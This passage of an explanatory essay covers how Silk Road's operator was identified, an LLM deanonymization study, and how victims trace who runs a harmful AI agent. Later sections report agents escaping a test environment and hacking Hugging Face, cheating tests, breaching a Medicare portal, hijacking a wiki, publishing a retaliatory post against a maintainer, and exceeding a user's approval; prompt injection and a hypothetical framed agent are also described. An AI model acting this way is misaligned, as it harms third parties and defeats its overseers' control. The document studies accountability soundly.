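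Both rulings concerned phone locations, and lower courts may still treat internet addresses differently. In 2021, after *Carpenter*, a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the same kind of order that the Silk Road investigators had used. The company Grainger had traced attacks on its systems to a single IP address in an apartment building where a disgruntled former employee, Edward Soybel, lived. IP address records then helped the FBI confirm that he was responsible, according to Justia's *United States v. Soybel* (2021). The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Edward Soybel* called such orders "analogous in all material respects" to the recording of phone numbers.

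A defendant could now reply that going online at home is as ordinary as carrying a phone. The government could answer that address orders record connections rather than movements, a distinction the Second Circuit also drew in Ulbricht's case. Until the courts settle this, an investigator with probable cause would be safer getting a warrant.

### How the FBI found the server

The government has never satisfactorily explained how it located Silk Road's main server in Iceland. The day after the arrest, The Register pointed out that the FBI's complaint left this out. Nearly a year later, Tarbell said that he and a colleague had typed entries into Silk Road's login page in early June 2013 and examined the data that came back. Some of it carried an IP address that did not belong to any known Tor computer. Tarbell said that when he typed that address into an ordinary browser, he saw the login page's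 distorted text, which users had to copy to prove they were human.

Joshua Horowitz, one of Ulbricht's lawyers, compared this account with the server's own files in *Declaration of Joshua J. Horowitz* (2014). He explained that Silk Road's visitors connected through Tor to a front-end server, which fetched pages from a back-end server in Iceland. The Icelandic server was configured to send those pages only to the front-end server. The government identified 19 lines in the access logs from 11 June as the FBI's visit. Those lines recorded requests for phpMyAdmin, a common tool for managing databases, but none for Silk Road's login page.

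Horowitz was working for the defence, but Nicholas Weaver, an outside researcher, reached the same conclusion. He told Krebs on Security (2014) that the settings had not changed since 6 June, so the FBI could not have seen the login page in an ordinary browser five days later. Errata Security (2014) also did not believe Tarbell, and suggested that another agency might have supplied the address.

Tarbell may have misidentified the page innocently, since he was describing events from fifteen months earlier and phpMyAdmin has its own login page. That would explain the browser visit but not how he got the server's address. A leak of some kind is plausible, because Ulbricht's log recorded that addresses of Silk Road servers had leaked in March and May 2013. A researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *FBI's account of locating Silk Road's server disputed by researchers* thought it more likely that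 the FBI had exploited a flaw in the login page.

The FBI could have settled much of this by saving the data it examined. Horowitz noted that a popular free program for examining such data prompts users to save before they close it. The government replied that it knew of no record from the time except the 19 log lines. Nobody can check Tarbell's account by repeating his steps, as anyone can with the web search that led to Ulbricht's name.

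Judge Forrest did not settle the dispute because Ulbricht would not claim a privacy interest in the server under oath, even when she gave him a last chance to do so. Prosecutors could not have used such a statement to prove his guilt, but they could have used it to contradict him if he testified.

The dispute matters more to whether the government should have been able to use its evidence than to whether it had the right man, since an unlawful search wouldn't change what was on Ulbricht's screen in the library. Forrest wrote that the later orders and warrants rested in large part on what investigators learned from the server, so an unlawful search could have put much of the case at risk. However, Icelandic police had copied the server under an Icelandic court order, and US constitutional limits generally don't apply to foreign police acting in their own country.

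### The agents who stole from Silk Road

Carl Force of the Drug Enforcement Administration and Shaun Bridges of the Secret Service worked on the separate Baltimore investigation. Force's official job was to pose as a drug dealer called "Nob" and talk to Dread Pirate Roberts. He kept the $40,000 that Nob received for false documents and another $50,000 for supposed inside information. Through a secret account, "French Maid", he sold Dread Pirate Roberts information about the investigation for about $100,000. Through another, "DeathFromAbove", he demanded $250,000 to keep quiet about Dread Pirate Roberts's identity, but he named the wrong man. Law enforcement did not know about this account until Ulbricht's lawyers identified it during the trial.

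Bridges was the Baltimore team's computer forensics expert. In January 2013 the team arrested a Silk Road employee and gained control of his administrator account, "Flush". According to the complaint against the two agents (Gambaryan, 2015, *Criminal Complaint*), Bridges used the account to reset other users' passwords and take $350,000 in bitcoins, then received about $820,000 from Mt. Gox between March and May. Two days after the last transfer, he signed the sworn statement for a warrant to seize millions of dollars from Mt. Gox and its owner. Both agents pleaded guilty to money laundering and obstruction of justice, and Force also admitted extortion. Force received 78 months in prison and Bridges 71.

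The thefts gave the defence a serious argument, because two investigators had been able to act through other people's accounts on the site and both had reasons to hide what they had done. Prosecutors disclosed the investigation into Force only shortly before the trial, and the judge kept the details from the jury to protect a secret grand jury inquiry. The defence did not learn about Bridges until after the verdict. Gambaryan described the Baltimore and New York investigations as independent, but Dratel argued that they had been coordinated and combined.

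Even on Dratel's view, the corruption casts doubt on only some of the evidence. It is a good reason to distrust site records that either agent could have altered, especially after they gained the administrator account in January 2013. The Second Circuit inferred that prosecutors had excluded anything Force might have touched from their trial evidence. Neither man's access to Silk Road can explain Ulbricht's photographs from Thailand, the notes in his bin or the chat on his screen.

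The government also made an attribution mistake when it investigated the agents. Before the trial, it named Force as the suspect in the $350,000 theft, but its later complaint attributed the theft to Bridges. Both men had access to the Flush account.

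## How much a slip proves, and how often one turns up

Gary Alford had found an email address that anyone could have typed, and many other people shared Ross Ulbricht's politics and location. Investigators can use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, to judge how strongly such links identify someone.

### Weighing links with odds

The method starts from the prior odds, meaning the odds that a particular person ran Silk Road before anyone looks at the links. Each link then gets a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of finding the link if the person ran the site, divided by the probability of finding it if they did not. A ratio of 1 makes a link worthless, and a ratio below 1 counts in the person's favour. Multiplying everything together gives the updated, or posterior, odds:

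posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of first link × ratio of second link × …

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100,000 people could plausibly have run Silk Road, so the prior odds for any one of them are about 1 to 100,000. A tie to the site's earliest advertisement has a likelihood ratio of 5,000, shared politics 10, and living in the right area 20. Together they multiply the odds by a million, which gives 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%.

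The calculation may be easier to follow as a count of people. If the real operator is certain to show all three links, a ratio of 5,000 means that one innocent person in 5,000 has a tie to the advertisement by chance, or about 20 people in the whole pool. If a tenth of those share the operator's politics, two are left. If each of them has a one in 20 chance of living in the right area, the expected number of innocent people left is 0.1, compared with one guilty person.

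But the 20 people would not be a random sample, because most would be early Bitcoin users, many of whom were libertarians. The Satoshi Nakamoto Institute's *The Legacy of the Dread Pirate Roberts* describes a University of Texas group devoted to Ludwig von Mises that became the first Bitcoin student group the writer knew of. If half of the 20 share the politics, the political link has a ratio of only 2. Ten people then remain instead of two, and the final odds fall to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

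Multiplying the ratios also requires the links to be independent, meaning that if the suspect is the wrong person, finding one link doesn't make another more likely. The user "altoid" promoted Silk Road on three forums, but the same person probably wrote all the posts, so they should not count as three separate ties to Ulbricht. The size of the pool matters just as much. With a million plausible people instead of 100,000, the original three ratios would give only even odds.

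Nobody measured such ratios in the Silk Road investigation, and the method can't supply them. But an investigator who uses it has to ask how many innocent people would show the same link. Homeland Security agent Jared Der-Yeghiayan could have asked this about his evidence against Anand Athavale and Mark Karpeles.

### Anand Athavale's writing habits

Dread Pirate Roberts linked to articles on mises.org, a libertarian website, at the bottom of his forum profile. Der-Yeghiayan therefore read the site's forum, where he found a user called "Liberty Student" and connected that user with Athavale, a Canadian. He then compared Liberty Student's posts with everything he had by Dread Pirate Roberts.

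In the Southern District of New York transcript for 21 January 2015, Ulbricht's lawyer Joshua Dratel questions Der-Yeghiayan about more than two dozen habits that the two writers shared. Both wrote "alot" and "lemme", spelled "route" as "rout" and sometimes ended sentences with "amigo". Both discussed agorism, a strand of libertarianism that favours black markets, and the writers Murray Rothbard and Samuel Konkin. Der-Yeghiayan sent the posts to an English professor for analysis. According to Dratel, Der-Yeghiayan concluded in one of his reports that the comparison had produced a "highly likely target".

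A long list like this can look like overwhelming evidence. If someone gave each of 27 habits a ratio of only 2 and multiplied them, the product would be about 134 million. In the invented pool of 100,000 people, the odds that Athavale ran Silk Road would then be more than 1,000 to 1 in favor.

Many of the habits should have been given a ratio close to 1. Der-Yeghiayan agreed in court that people all over mises.org discussed agorism, Rothbard and Konkin, so these interests hardly distinguished Athavale from the forum's other members. The interests weren't independent either, since anyone who writes about agorism is likely to mention Konkin, who developed it. Every difference between the two writers should also have lowered the odds, but the list read out in court contained only similarities, so it didn't show how many differences there were.

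Der-Yeghiayan was at least searching the right website. Ulbricht had a mises.org profile under his own name, with his photograph. Schneier's *Silk Road Author Arrested Due to Bad Operational Security* (2013) also noted that the Google+ profile connected with Ulbricht's Gmail address listed favourite videos from mises.org. The shared politics had led Der-Yeghiayan to a community that included Ulbricht, but he could not tell from politics alone which member to investigate.

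Der-Yeghiayan did not explain in that day's testimony why he had dropped Athavale. Judge Katherine Forrest said only that the similarities were among the facts that "eventually circumstantially fell off". Prosecutor Serrin Turner called the comparison "quite silly when you look at it closely".

### Mark Karpeles's server

The evidence against Karpeles was better, because he controlled the server behind the website that explained how to reach Silk Road. According to SecurityWeek, Der-Yeghiayan wrote in his August 2013 warrant application that he believed Karpeles owned and hosted Silk Road. The warrant to search Karpeles's email was granted, so the evidence was enough for probable cause even though he was the wrong man.

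Karpeles rented server space to many customers, who could pay in bitcoins. If he had kept the server for his own websites, it would have been a very strong link. Suppose, to invent another figure, that ten hosting companies accepted bitcoins and Silk Road's founder chose one at random. The founder would have had a one in ten chance of choosing Karpeles's company, so the ratio for this link could be at most 10.

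Karpeles's website and Silk Road both used MediaWiki, a free program for building reference pages. Dratel pointed out that both sites used the same outdated version, which made the match stronger evidence because fewer sites would have been using it. But Der-Yeghiayan did not know how many, and without that number nobody could tell whether to give the match a ratio of 2 or 200. An informant had also told Der-Yeghiayan that Karpeles operated Bitcointalk, which ran on the same software as Silk Road's forum. That software was free too, and according to the US Department of Justice, the agent never found direct evidence that the informant was right.

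Der-Yeghiayan also looked into Ashley Barr, an employee of Karpeles. The *USA v. Ulbricht transcript* for 20 January 2015 records that in 2012 he thought Barr was Karpeles's right-hand man, but later learned that the two had fallen out. Some of his information about Barr came from a web page, probably a LinkedIn profile. Forrest would not let the defence use the page to prove Barr's technical skills, because she did not know who had written it. She also decided to strike Der-Yeghiayan's past suspicions of Karpeles from the record. Prosecutors had argued that an investigator's beliefs are not evidence, whether they concern the defendant or someone else.

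Karpeles's emails eventually showed that the website belonged to a customer, but Der-Yeghiayan agreed at trial that they arrived months after Ulbricht's arrest. They therefore cannot explain why investigators turned to Ulbricht in September 2013. It seems that Karpeles stopped being the main suspect because a better one had appeared, and that the evidence clearing him came later. That evidence included a file on Ulbricht's laptop with the same false name, address and phone number used to register the website. The Register's *Mt Gox Bitcoin baron* (2015) reported that Karpeles denied being Dread Pirate Roberts.

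Karpeles might have been more useful as a witness. In July 2013 his lawyer told prosecutors in Baltimore that Karpeles would give them information about someone he suspected of running Silk Road, in return for immunity from charges over his exchange. They tried to arrange a meeting in Guam, but it never took place. After Ulbricht's arrest, the lawyer sent prosecutors in New York the records of the Mt. Gox account that investigators then tied to Ulbricht, and said that the Baltimore prosecutors already had them.

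### Silk Road 2.0 and AlphaBay

Two later cases give some idea of whether Ulbricht's slip was unusual. In November 2014 agents arrested Blake Benthall in San Francisco. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that he had run a successor market, Silk Road 2.0, under the name "Defcon" since about December 2013. According to Techdirt's *Guy Accused Of Operating Silk Road 2.0 Arrested In SF* (2014), he had taken the site over from its original creator, so this market did change hands, as Ulbricht's lawyers claimed the first one had.

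An undercover Homeland Security agent worked for Silk Road 2.0 from the beginning. According to the complaint, as quoted by Krebs on Security, the site's founders invited the agent to their planning forum on 7 October 2013, six days after Ulbricht's arrest, and made the agent a moderator the next day. Hoffmann (2015) notes in *What We've Learnt From the Benthall Criminal Complaint?* that the agent earned about $32,000 for this work in 2014 and discussed the theft of the site's bitcoins with Defcon.

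The agent could see what Defcon did, but Benthall's name came from the server. According to Krebs on Security (2014), the FBI identified the server in May 2014, and the hosting company's records showed that whoever controlled it used Benthall's personal email address. The Daily Dot reported that Google's records gave Benthall's name and that an IP address from the email account matched one used to administer the site. Techdirt pointed out that the complaint, like the one against Ulbricht, did not make clear how the FBI had found the server.

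AlphaBay opened in 2014 and, according to FBI officials, grew to ten times the size of Silk Road. The Daily Beast's *The Mistake That Brought Down AlphaBay, the Dark Web's Biggest Market* reports that undercover investigators started buying drugs and forged licences there within a year but had trouble finding out who ran it. In December 2016 they learned that the welcome emails sent to new members two years earlier had contained a personal Hotmail address. Vice's *Alleged Dark Web Kingpin Doxed Himself With His Personal Hotmail Address* explains that the address was in the header, the technical part of an email that most people never look at, and that the forum's password-recovery messages had the same flaw.

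The address included the name "Alex" and the number 91. SiliconANGLE (2017) reported that investigators found it belonged to Alexandre Cazes, a Canadian born in October 1991. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup* adds that Cazes had used some of the same identifiers on other websites. No jury considered this evidence. According to UNODC, the United Nations crime office, Cazes apparently killed himself in July 2017 after about a week in Thai custody.

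All three men had apparently used a personal email address for part of an otherwise hidden business. Ulbricht's had been public for about twenty months when Alford found it, and Cazes's had been in members' inboxes for two years. The cases differed mainly in what investigators needed before they could see the address. Anyone with a search engine could find Ulbricht's, but investigators needed an old email from the site to see Cazes's and had to find the server before they could see Benthall's. Ulbricht's slip therefore looks fairly typical in kind, but less typical in how easily someone could find it.

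### The operators nobody caught

Three solved cases show how some operators got caught, but not what share of operators get caught. Solved cases are available to study because the investigations succeeded, which creates a selection effect. Suppose police have identified ten operators, all through a personal email address. If only ten people ever ran such markets, a slip gave away all of them, but if 100 did, 90 got away.

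There seems to be no usable figure for the real share. To calculate one, a researcher would need to count everyone who had ever run a market, including people whose names nobody knows. Even when a market closes, outsiders may not be able to tell whether its operator was arrested or escaped unless the police announce it. When AlphaBay disappeared, people at first suspected an exit scam, in which a market's operators run off with their customers' money.

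Operators who remain unidentified probably made fewer slips than those who were caught, so the solved cases likely make operators in general look more careless than they are. The court papers may also omit the first lead, because they describe the evidence that prosecutors chose to disclose.

A slip is also useless unless somebody notices it. Eileen Ormsby, a journalist who was writing a book about Silk Road, found altoid's posts on Shroomery and Bitcointalk on her own and concluded that the site's owner had written them. But Ormsby (2013), in *How many pirates are there?*, admitted that she had missed the Gmail address, so she had found the same username as Alford but not the owner's name.

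### Matching writers with language models

Computers can now do much of this reading. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models could identify people from their pseudonymous posts. The study measured recall, the share of findable people the system identified correctly, and precision, the share of the system's answers that were right.

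One test used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from a summary of each person's posts, and an AI agent then searched the web for the author. It identified 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, so 90% of its identifications were right. It usually gave no answer for the rest. The cost was one to four dollars per person. The agent identified only nine of 36 Reddit users who had discussed software careers in fairly generic terms.

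A larger test started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The system worked in four steps:

1. A model summarised what each account revealed about its owner.
2. The system compared the summaries numerically and shortlisted the 100 most similar accounts.
3. One model chose the likeliest account or declined to choose, and a stronger model checked the choice.
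4. The stronger model gave a confidence score, and the researchers accepted only matches above a chosen score.

At 99% precision, recall was 45%, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. Recall fell gradually as the pool of candidates grew. At 90% precision, it was 68% with 1,000 candidates and 55% with 89,000, and the researchers extrapolated that it would be about 45% with a million.

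The system was much better at matching people who had written more. Using only Reddit users' comments about films, its recall at 90% precision was 3% for people who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48% for those who had mentioned at least ten. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' histories into two parts at least a year apart, with at least 100 comments in each. The system matched about a third of the users at 99% precision.

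These people were probably easier to identify than someone who is hiding. The Hacker News users had openly linked their accounts to their names, and two parts of one Reddit history naturally resemble each other. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may therefore be too high, but argue that the rate of wrong answers should also apply to real cases. That seems optimistic for cases like Athavale's, where the innocent candidates belong to the same small community as the person sought and share many of that person's interests.

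### When the right person is not in the pool

In most of the tests, every person the system looked for had a match among the candidates. An investigator usually can't be sure of that. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how precision changes with π, the share of searches in which a match exists:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

T is the rate of correct answers when a match exists, F is the rate of wrong answers when a match exists, and N is the rate at which the system names somebody when no match exists. Suppose, with invented figures, that T is 50% and that F and N are both 0.5%. If every search has a match, precision is 99%. If only one search in 100 has a match, precision is 50%. At one in 1,000, it is about 9%, so ten out of eleven people the system names are wrongly named. Precision falls only because matches are rarer, since T, F and N are the same in all three cases.

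A stricter threshold can reduce these errors, but the system then finds fewer people. Lermen and colleagues report that a version of their system would still reach 9% recall at 90% precision if only one search in 10,000 had a match. The experiment was too small to establish this. By their formula, reaching that precision would require the system to name an innocent person in no more than about one in a million searches without a match, and they ran only about 5,000 such searches. Even if it made no mistakes in those 5,000, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,700, which would lower precision to about 1.5%.

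The main change for old posts is cost. For a few dollars, a model can collect someone's city, job and hobbies from hundreds of comments that no investigator would have had time to read. The tests worked without usernames or email addresses, so a writer who avoided Ulbricht's slip could still be identified. A writer who left very little text would be much harder to find.

Faster searching also makes it easier to accuse the wrong person. Der-Yeghiayan spent a good deal of time listing similarities between Athavale and Dread Pirate Roberts, whereas a model could produce a persuasive list for any number of innocent people. Looking for contradictions helps guard against this. When Lermen and colleagues used an agent to try to identify scientists from published interviews, it named 11 people, and they rejected two because details in the interviews did not fit.

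A match from such a system is therefore a lead, and investigators need to check it against evidence the system did not use. If a model picked someone partly because of their location, investigators can't count that location again as separate evidence. The package of forged documents addressed to Ulbricht's apartment was a much better check on Alford's lead because it was independent of anything Ulbricht had posted.

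## Who must be identified when an AI agent causes harm

Investigators looking for Dread Pirate Roberts had to find one person. Ross Ulbricht wrote the posts, held the signing key and collected the commissions, so the good evidence all led to him. When an AI agent causes harm, several parties may divide those roles among them, and they may not know one another. An investigator has to decide which of them to look for before choosing a method.

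### The parties behind an agent

Suppose a travel company offers its customers an agent that can write and send emails. A customer called Mina asks it to get a refund from a hotel. The agent sends the hotel's manager 300 emails overnight, some threatening to report the hotel for fraud.

An agent instance wrote those emails. An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task and memory. The travel company may start thousands of instances a day, and this one may have shut down before the manager woke up. It used an email account, which the manager can see, and the company's account with the model vendor, which she can't. The company is the operator, because it deployed the agent and holds the vendor account. Mina is the user, because she gave the agent its task. People who run agents on their own laptops are both operator and user. Here, the vendor's records identify only the company,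 which would have to search its own records to find Mina.

An outsider may also be involved. Agents read web pages and messages as they work, and someone can hide an instruction there that the agent follows as if its user had given it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If a rival hotel had planted such an instruction in an online review, the rival would have caused the threats, and neither Mina nor the company would have wanted them.

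The manager could write back and ask the agent what it is. As in the intrusion that Arbel and colleagues imagine, the answer "Claude" would at best tell her who made the model. Huge numbers of people use the same model, so its name would do little to identify the operator. The operator could also have instructed the agent to give a different answer. If the model is open-weight, its developer may never have dealt with the operator.

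In the full version of Arbel and colleagues' scenario, set in 2030, someone accepts an app's offer to speed up their home internet. A Claude agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on GPT-7 and sends small open-weight Qwen agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody acknowledges the Claude agent that approved the connection.

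Arbel and colleagues then suppose that the real culprit was a stranger who had bypassed the safety rules of a single GPT-7 instance. The stranger had the instance build a network of hijacked home computers, and the instance's Qwen helpers set a trap for an innocent Claude agent. An investigator who started from the name in the log would first examine the wrong company's model.

They argue that the law should look for the humans best able to control what an agent did. This is more practical than looking for the instance, which may no longer exist. But they expect resistance even from people who have done nothing wrong, because anyone who makes or uses agents risks a lawsuit and so has some reason to prefer that agents' actions be hard to trace. A rule that relied on operators to label their agents voluntarily would meet the same resistance.

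### What the victim has and what the vendor has

The hotel manager has the emails, the sender's address and the times, while the vendor has a log entry for each call to its model. In the system Chocron and colleagues describe, each entry records the input, output, time, session and account. The vendor does not see which tools the agent then used, or whether anyone received the text. A threatening email could look like dialogue for a novel to the vendor. If the agent sent the same draft many times, the log might show it only once.

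Even if the manager guessed the right vendor, the vendor would have to find one conversation among an enormous number of them. One proposed remedy is a canary, distinctive content that the agent reads and the vendor can later search for.

Other parties also have evidence. The email provider knows what the travel company entered when it opened the address. The travel company has the most to lose by handing over its evidence, but it may have nearly everything: Mina's request, its own standing instructions to the agent and a list of the emails sent.

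Chocron and colleagues point out that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people. They use many of the same accounts and networks and leave much of the same data behind. The vendor's log is another source of data. It exists even for many open-weight models, because companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI host them for customers. There is no such log if the operator runs the model on their own machines.

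Some serious attackers have used vendors anyway. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly thirty targets. They also cite a lone operator who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies, so each vendor had only part of the record. But such cases are more likely to be discovered when a vendor has logs, so they can't show how many attackers avoid vendors.

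### Which of Silk Road's links remain

Most of the evidence against Ulbricht has some counterpart for an agent's operator, but its value changes a good deal.

| Link | Silk Road | An agent's operator | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier life online | Old forum posts led to a job advertisement with Ulbricht's email address | A new agent has no past, and its messages need not connect to anything its operator once posted | Mostly vanishes |
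| Email | Ulbricht gave his personal Gmail address | Somebody has to open the agent's accounts, though perhaps with an address created for the agent | Remains |
| Payment | The blockchain tied bitcoins on Ulbricht's laptop to Silk Road's servers | An operator who uses a vendor usually has to pay it, often repeatedly | Remains, and may be stronger |
| Login times | Agents compared Dread Pirate Roberts's activity with the times when Ulbricht was online | The agent can work at any hour, so only the operator's own logins follow the operator's day | Mostly vanishes |
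| Seized device | Agents took Ulbricht's laptop while he was logged in as Dread Pirate Roberts | A device may hold the agent's settings and passwords, but the operator need not be using it during the act | Weaker |
| Statement of intent | Ulbricht kept a journal and years of chats | The operator's instructions to the agent may survive on a device or in the vendor's log | Changes form |
| Record of model calls | None | The vendor logs each call against an account | New |
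| Reasoning before the act | Only what Ulbricht chose to write down | Many models write out reasoning as they work, and a vendor may keep it | New |

An AI agent has no earlier life online, which matters most when investigators are looking for a first lead. Gary Alford's search worked because Silk Road's founder had promoted the site himself, and an operator today could have an agent do that. Matching writers by what they reveal about themselves, as Lermen and colleagues did, would probably also work less well, because an agent's text reflects whatever persona the operator gave it and may contain nothing about the operator's city, job or hobbies.

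The test in the San Francisco library would also prove less with an AI agent, which could have answered Jared Der-Yeghiayan's request to look at a flagged post while its operator was asleep. Police might learn more by seeing whether the agent stops when they seize a particular machine. If it did, that would tie the agent to the machine, but police would still need to show who had set up the agent and what that person had asked it to do.

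Payments become more useful for identifying an operator because the operator may have to keep paying for as long as the agent runs. How much a payment reveals about the operator depends on how thoroughly the payer's identity was checked.

The agent's written reasoning has no real equivalent in the Silk Road case. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that described its own attack as "arguably unauthorized" before returning to its goal. That line may help explain why the agent acted as it did, but it is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack, even though a similar line in a person's diary would be strong evidence of a guilty mind.

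### Hugging Face: nine days

The OpenAI agents that escaped from their test environment broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, shows that a victim can learn a lot about an attack without finding out who is responsible. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events and had used AI to work out in hours what the intruders had done. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know which model the agents used or whether a vendor was hosting it.

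According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, but nothing at first linked it to Hugging Face. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company.

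OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised from this answer that both companies were investigating the same incident.

The matching credentials alone might not have been enough to identify the operator, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where another intruder could have found them too. But Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. An unrelated intruder would have been very unlikely to match on all three. Because of the server's name, Hugging Face may already have had a clue to the operator when it announced that the model was unknown.

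Identification took nine days from the start of the break-in and four from Hugging Face's announcement. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had ended and the FBI already knew about it. OpenAI's own dates are consistent with this.

Because OpenAI was not hiding, the companies compared their findings and made the connection. A criminal who found a victim's credentials among their own files would be very unlikely to offer to help replace them.

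### The Medicare portal: almost three months

In the Australian case, the operator, OpenAI, found the break-in in its own records and then told the victim. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the events from documents that a minister released to parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

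OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The company therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it.

The email identified the agent as OpenAI's, stating that one of the company's models had found a way into the server. But OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. They then spent several days checking that the weakness was real. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI apologised for its conduct in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), posted on 28 September. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without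 authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company also accepted that it should have notified the government more promptly.

Nobody in Australia had to trace the agent. Services Australia began its investigation in response to the email, and might never have asked who was responsible without it. Unlike a procedure that starts with a victim's complaint, a rule requiring operators to search their own logs and report what they find could help victims who haven't noticed any harm.

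Without such a duty, the victim depends on the operator's willingness to come forward. Nolan (2026) reports that in another incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published a story about it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the incident for weeks.

### Scott Shambaugh: an operator without a name

Scott Shambaugh volunteers as a maintainer of Matplotlib, a free and widely used program for drawing graphs. In February 2026 he rejected a code change proposed by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of keeping others out of the project. Shambaugh described the episode on his blog.

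Shambaugh could immediately see the accounts the agent used for its blog and on GitHub, the site that hosts Matplotlib's code, but neither included a person's name. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people can install on their own machines, so there was no central company to ask who had deployed it. He publicly invited the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred.

Later that month someone came forward anonymously. This person described the agent as a social experiment and denied ordering the post or reading it before the agent published it. They also said they had switched between models from several vendors, so no single vendor had a full record of what the agent did.

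Shambaugh learned something about the operator's motives only because the operator chose to write, and he still did not learn who the operator was. He could have tried to sue an unnamed defendant and asked a court to order GitHub to disclose its data on the account. But that takes time and money, and the data might have led only to an email address created for the agent.

OpenAI was a large company with security staff, complete logs and a reputation to protect. Shambaugh was dealing with a private person who had none of the same reasons to come forward. His case probably shows better what an ordinary victim can expect, although no police force with the power to demand records appears to have pursued it.

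### From identity to fault

Ulbricht's journal and chats showed that he knew what Silk Road sold and wanted it to grow. An account record may name the person who pays for an agent, but it doesn't show whether that person ordered the harm, neglected to prevent it or had no way to foresee it.

Australia's signals intelligence agency (ASD, 2026) discusses a small case in which finding the user was not the difficulty. An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The user wanted the classes but had not explicitly approved either step.

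In the hotel example, the same 300 emails could have at least five explanations, and different people would have to answer for them.

| What happened | Evidence that would help show it | Who could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mina told the agent to threaten the manager | Mina's request | Mina, and perhaps the company if it should have blocked the request |
| The company told its agents to get refunds by any means | Standing instructions to the agents | The company |
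| The company set no limit on messages and ignored earlier complaints | The agent's settings and the complaints | The company, for negligence |
| A rival hotel planted an instruction in a review | The review, and a log showing that the agent read it | The rival, and perhaps the company if it had left out a standard safeguard |
| The agent turned to threats although everyone had taken reasonable care | Ordinary instructions, sensible limits and no earlier warning | Possibly nobody, if the law requires fault |

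The model vendor might share the blame in any of these five cases if it knew that its model tended to threaten people and did not warn the travel company. The account record would be identical in all five. The evidence that distinguishes them is mostly instructions, settings and complaints, and the travel company holds nearly all of it.

Arbel and colleagues compare an AI agent's operator to an employer. When a Wal-Mart employee kills people, Wal-Mart should be held responsible if a manager ordered or encouraged the killings, or if the company could easily have prevented them through better hiring or supervision. Otherwise, the employee was acting for private reasons, and punishing only Wal-Mart would do little to prevent more killings. Arbel and colleagues think agents will often be in the employee's position, because operators cannot predict or watch every decision an agent makes.

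OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as the result of actions "that no human directed". The agents' attempts to cheat on a test make that believable, but it does not rule out negligence. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team had seen agents using an improvised message board and getting forbidden access to the internet. OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards for the test. It concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

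The Medicare agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports calls for OpenAI to be prosecuted. The company has admitted the agent was its own, so a trial would probably focus on what it knew and what it should have prevented.

In Shambaugh's case, by contrast, the unidentified operator has denied ordering the attack, but has the most to gain from saying so. Even if the denial is true, the operator may have been negligent, since they left the agent running for several days after the post appeared. The agent's instructions and the vendors' logs could help test this, but Shambaugh had no way to demand the logs.

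Sometimes an AI agent causes harm that nobody ordered and that reasonable care would not have prevented. For these cases, Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a new kind of company run by AI systems and owned by identifiable humans. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate, and a victim could claim compensation from the company's own assets. They expect the AI systems in charge to avoid causing harm because the systems would need those assets for their own goals. The deterrent relies on agents responding to financial penalties much as a business does, and a victim would still get nothing from an A-corp with no money.

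Lawmakers could instead make operators pay for the harm their agents cause whether or not they were at fault, as many legal systems do with owners of dangerous animals. The hotel manager would then need to prove only that the emails came from the travel company's agent and that they caused her loss. If she had to prove negligence, she would also need the agent's settings and the earlier complaints, and a prosecutor alleging intent would need the instructions.

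## Checking the identity of those who run agents

The hotel manager cannot claim anything from the travel company until she finds out that its agent sent the emails. Know-your-customer rules already require banks to check who holds each account, and some officials and companies want similar checks on the people who run AI agents.

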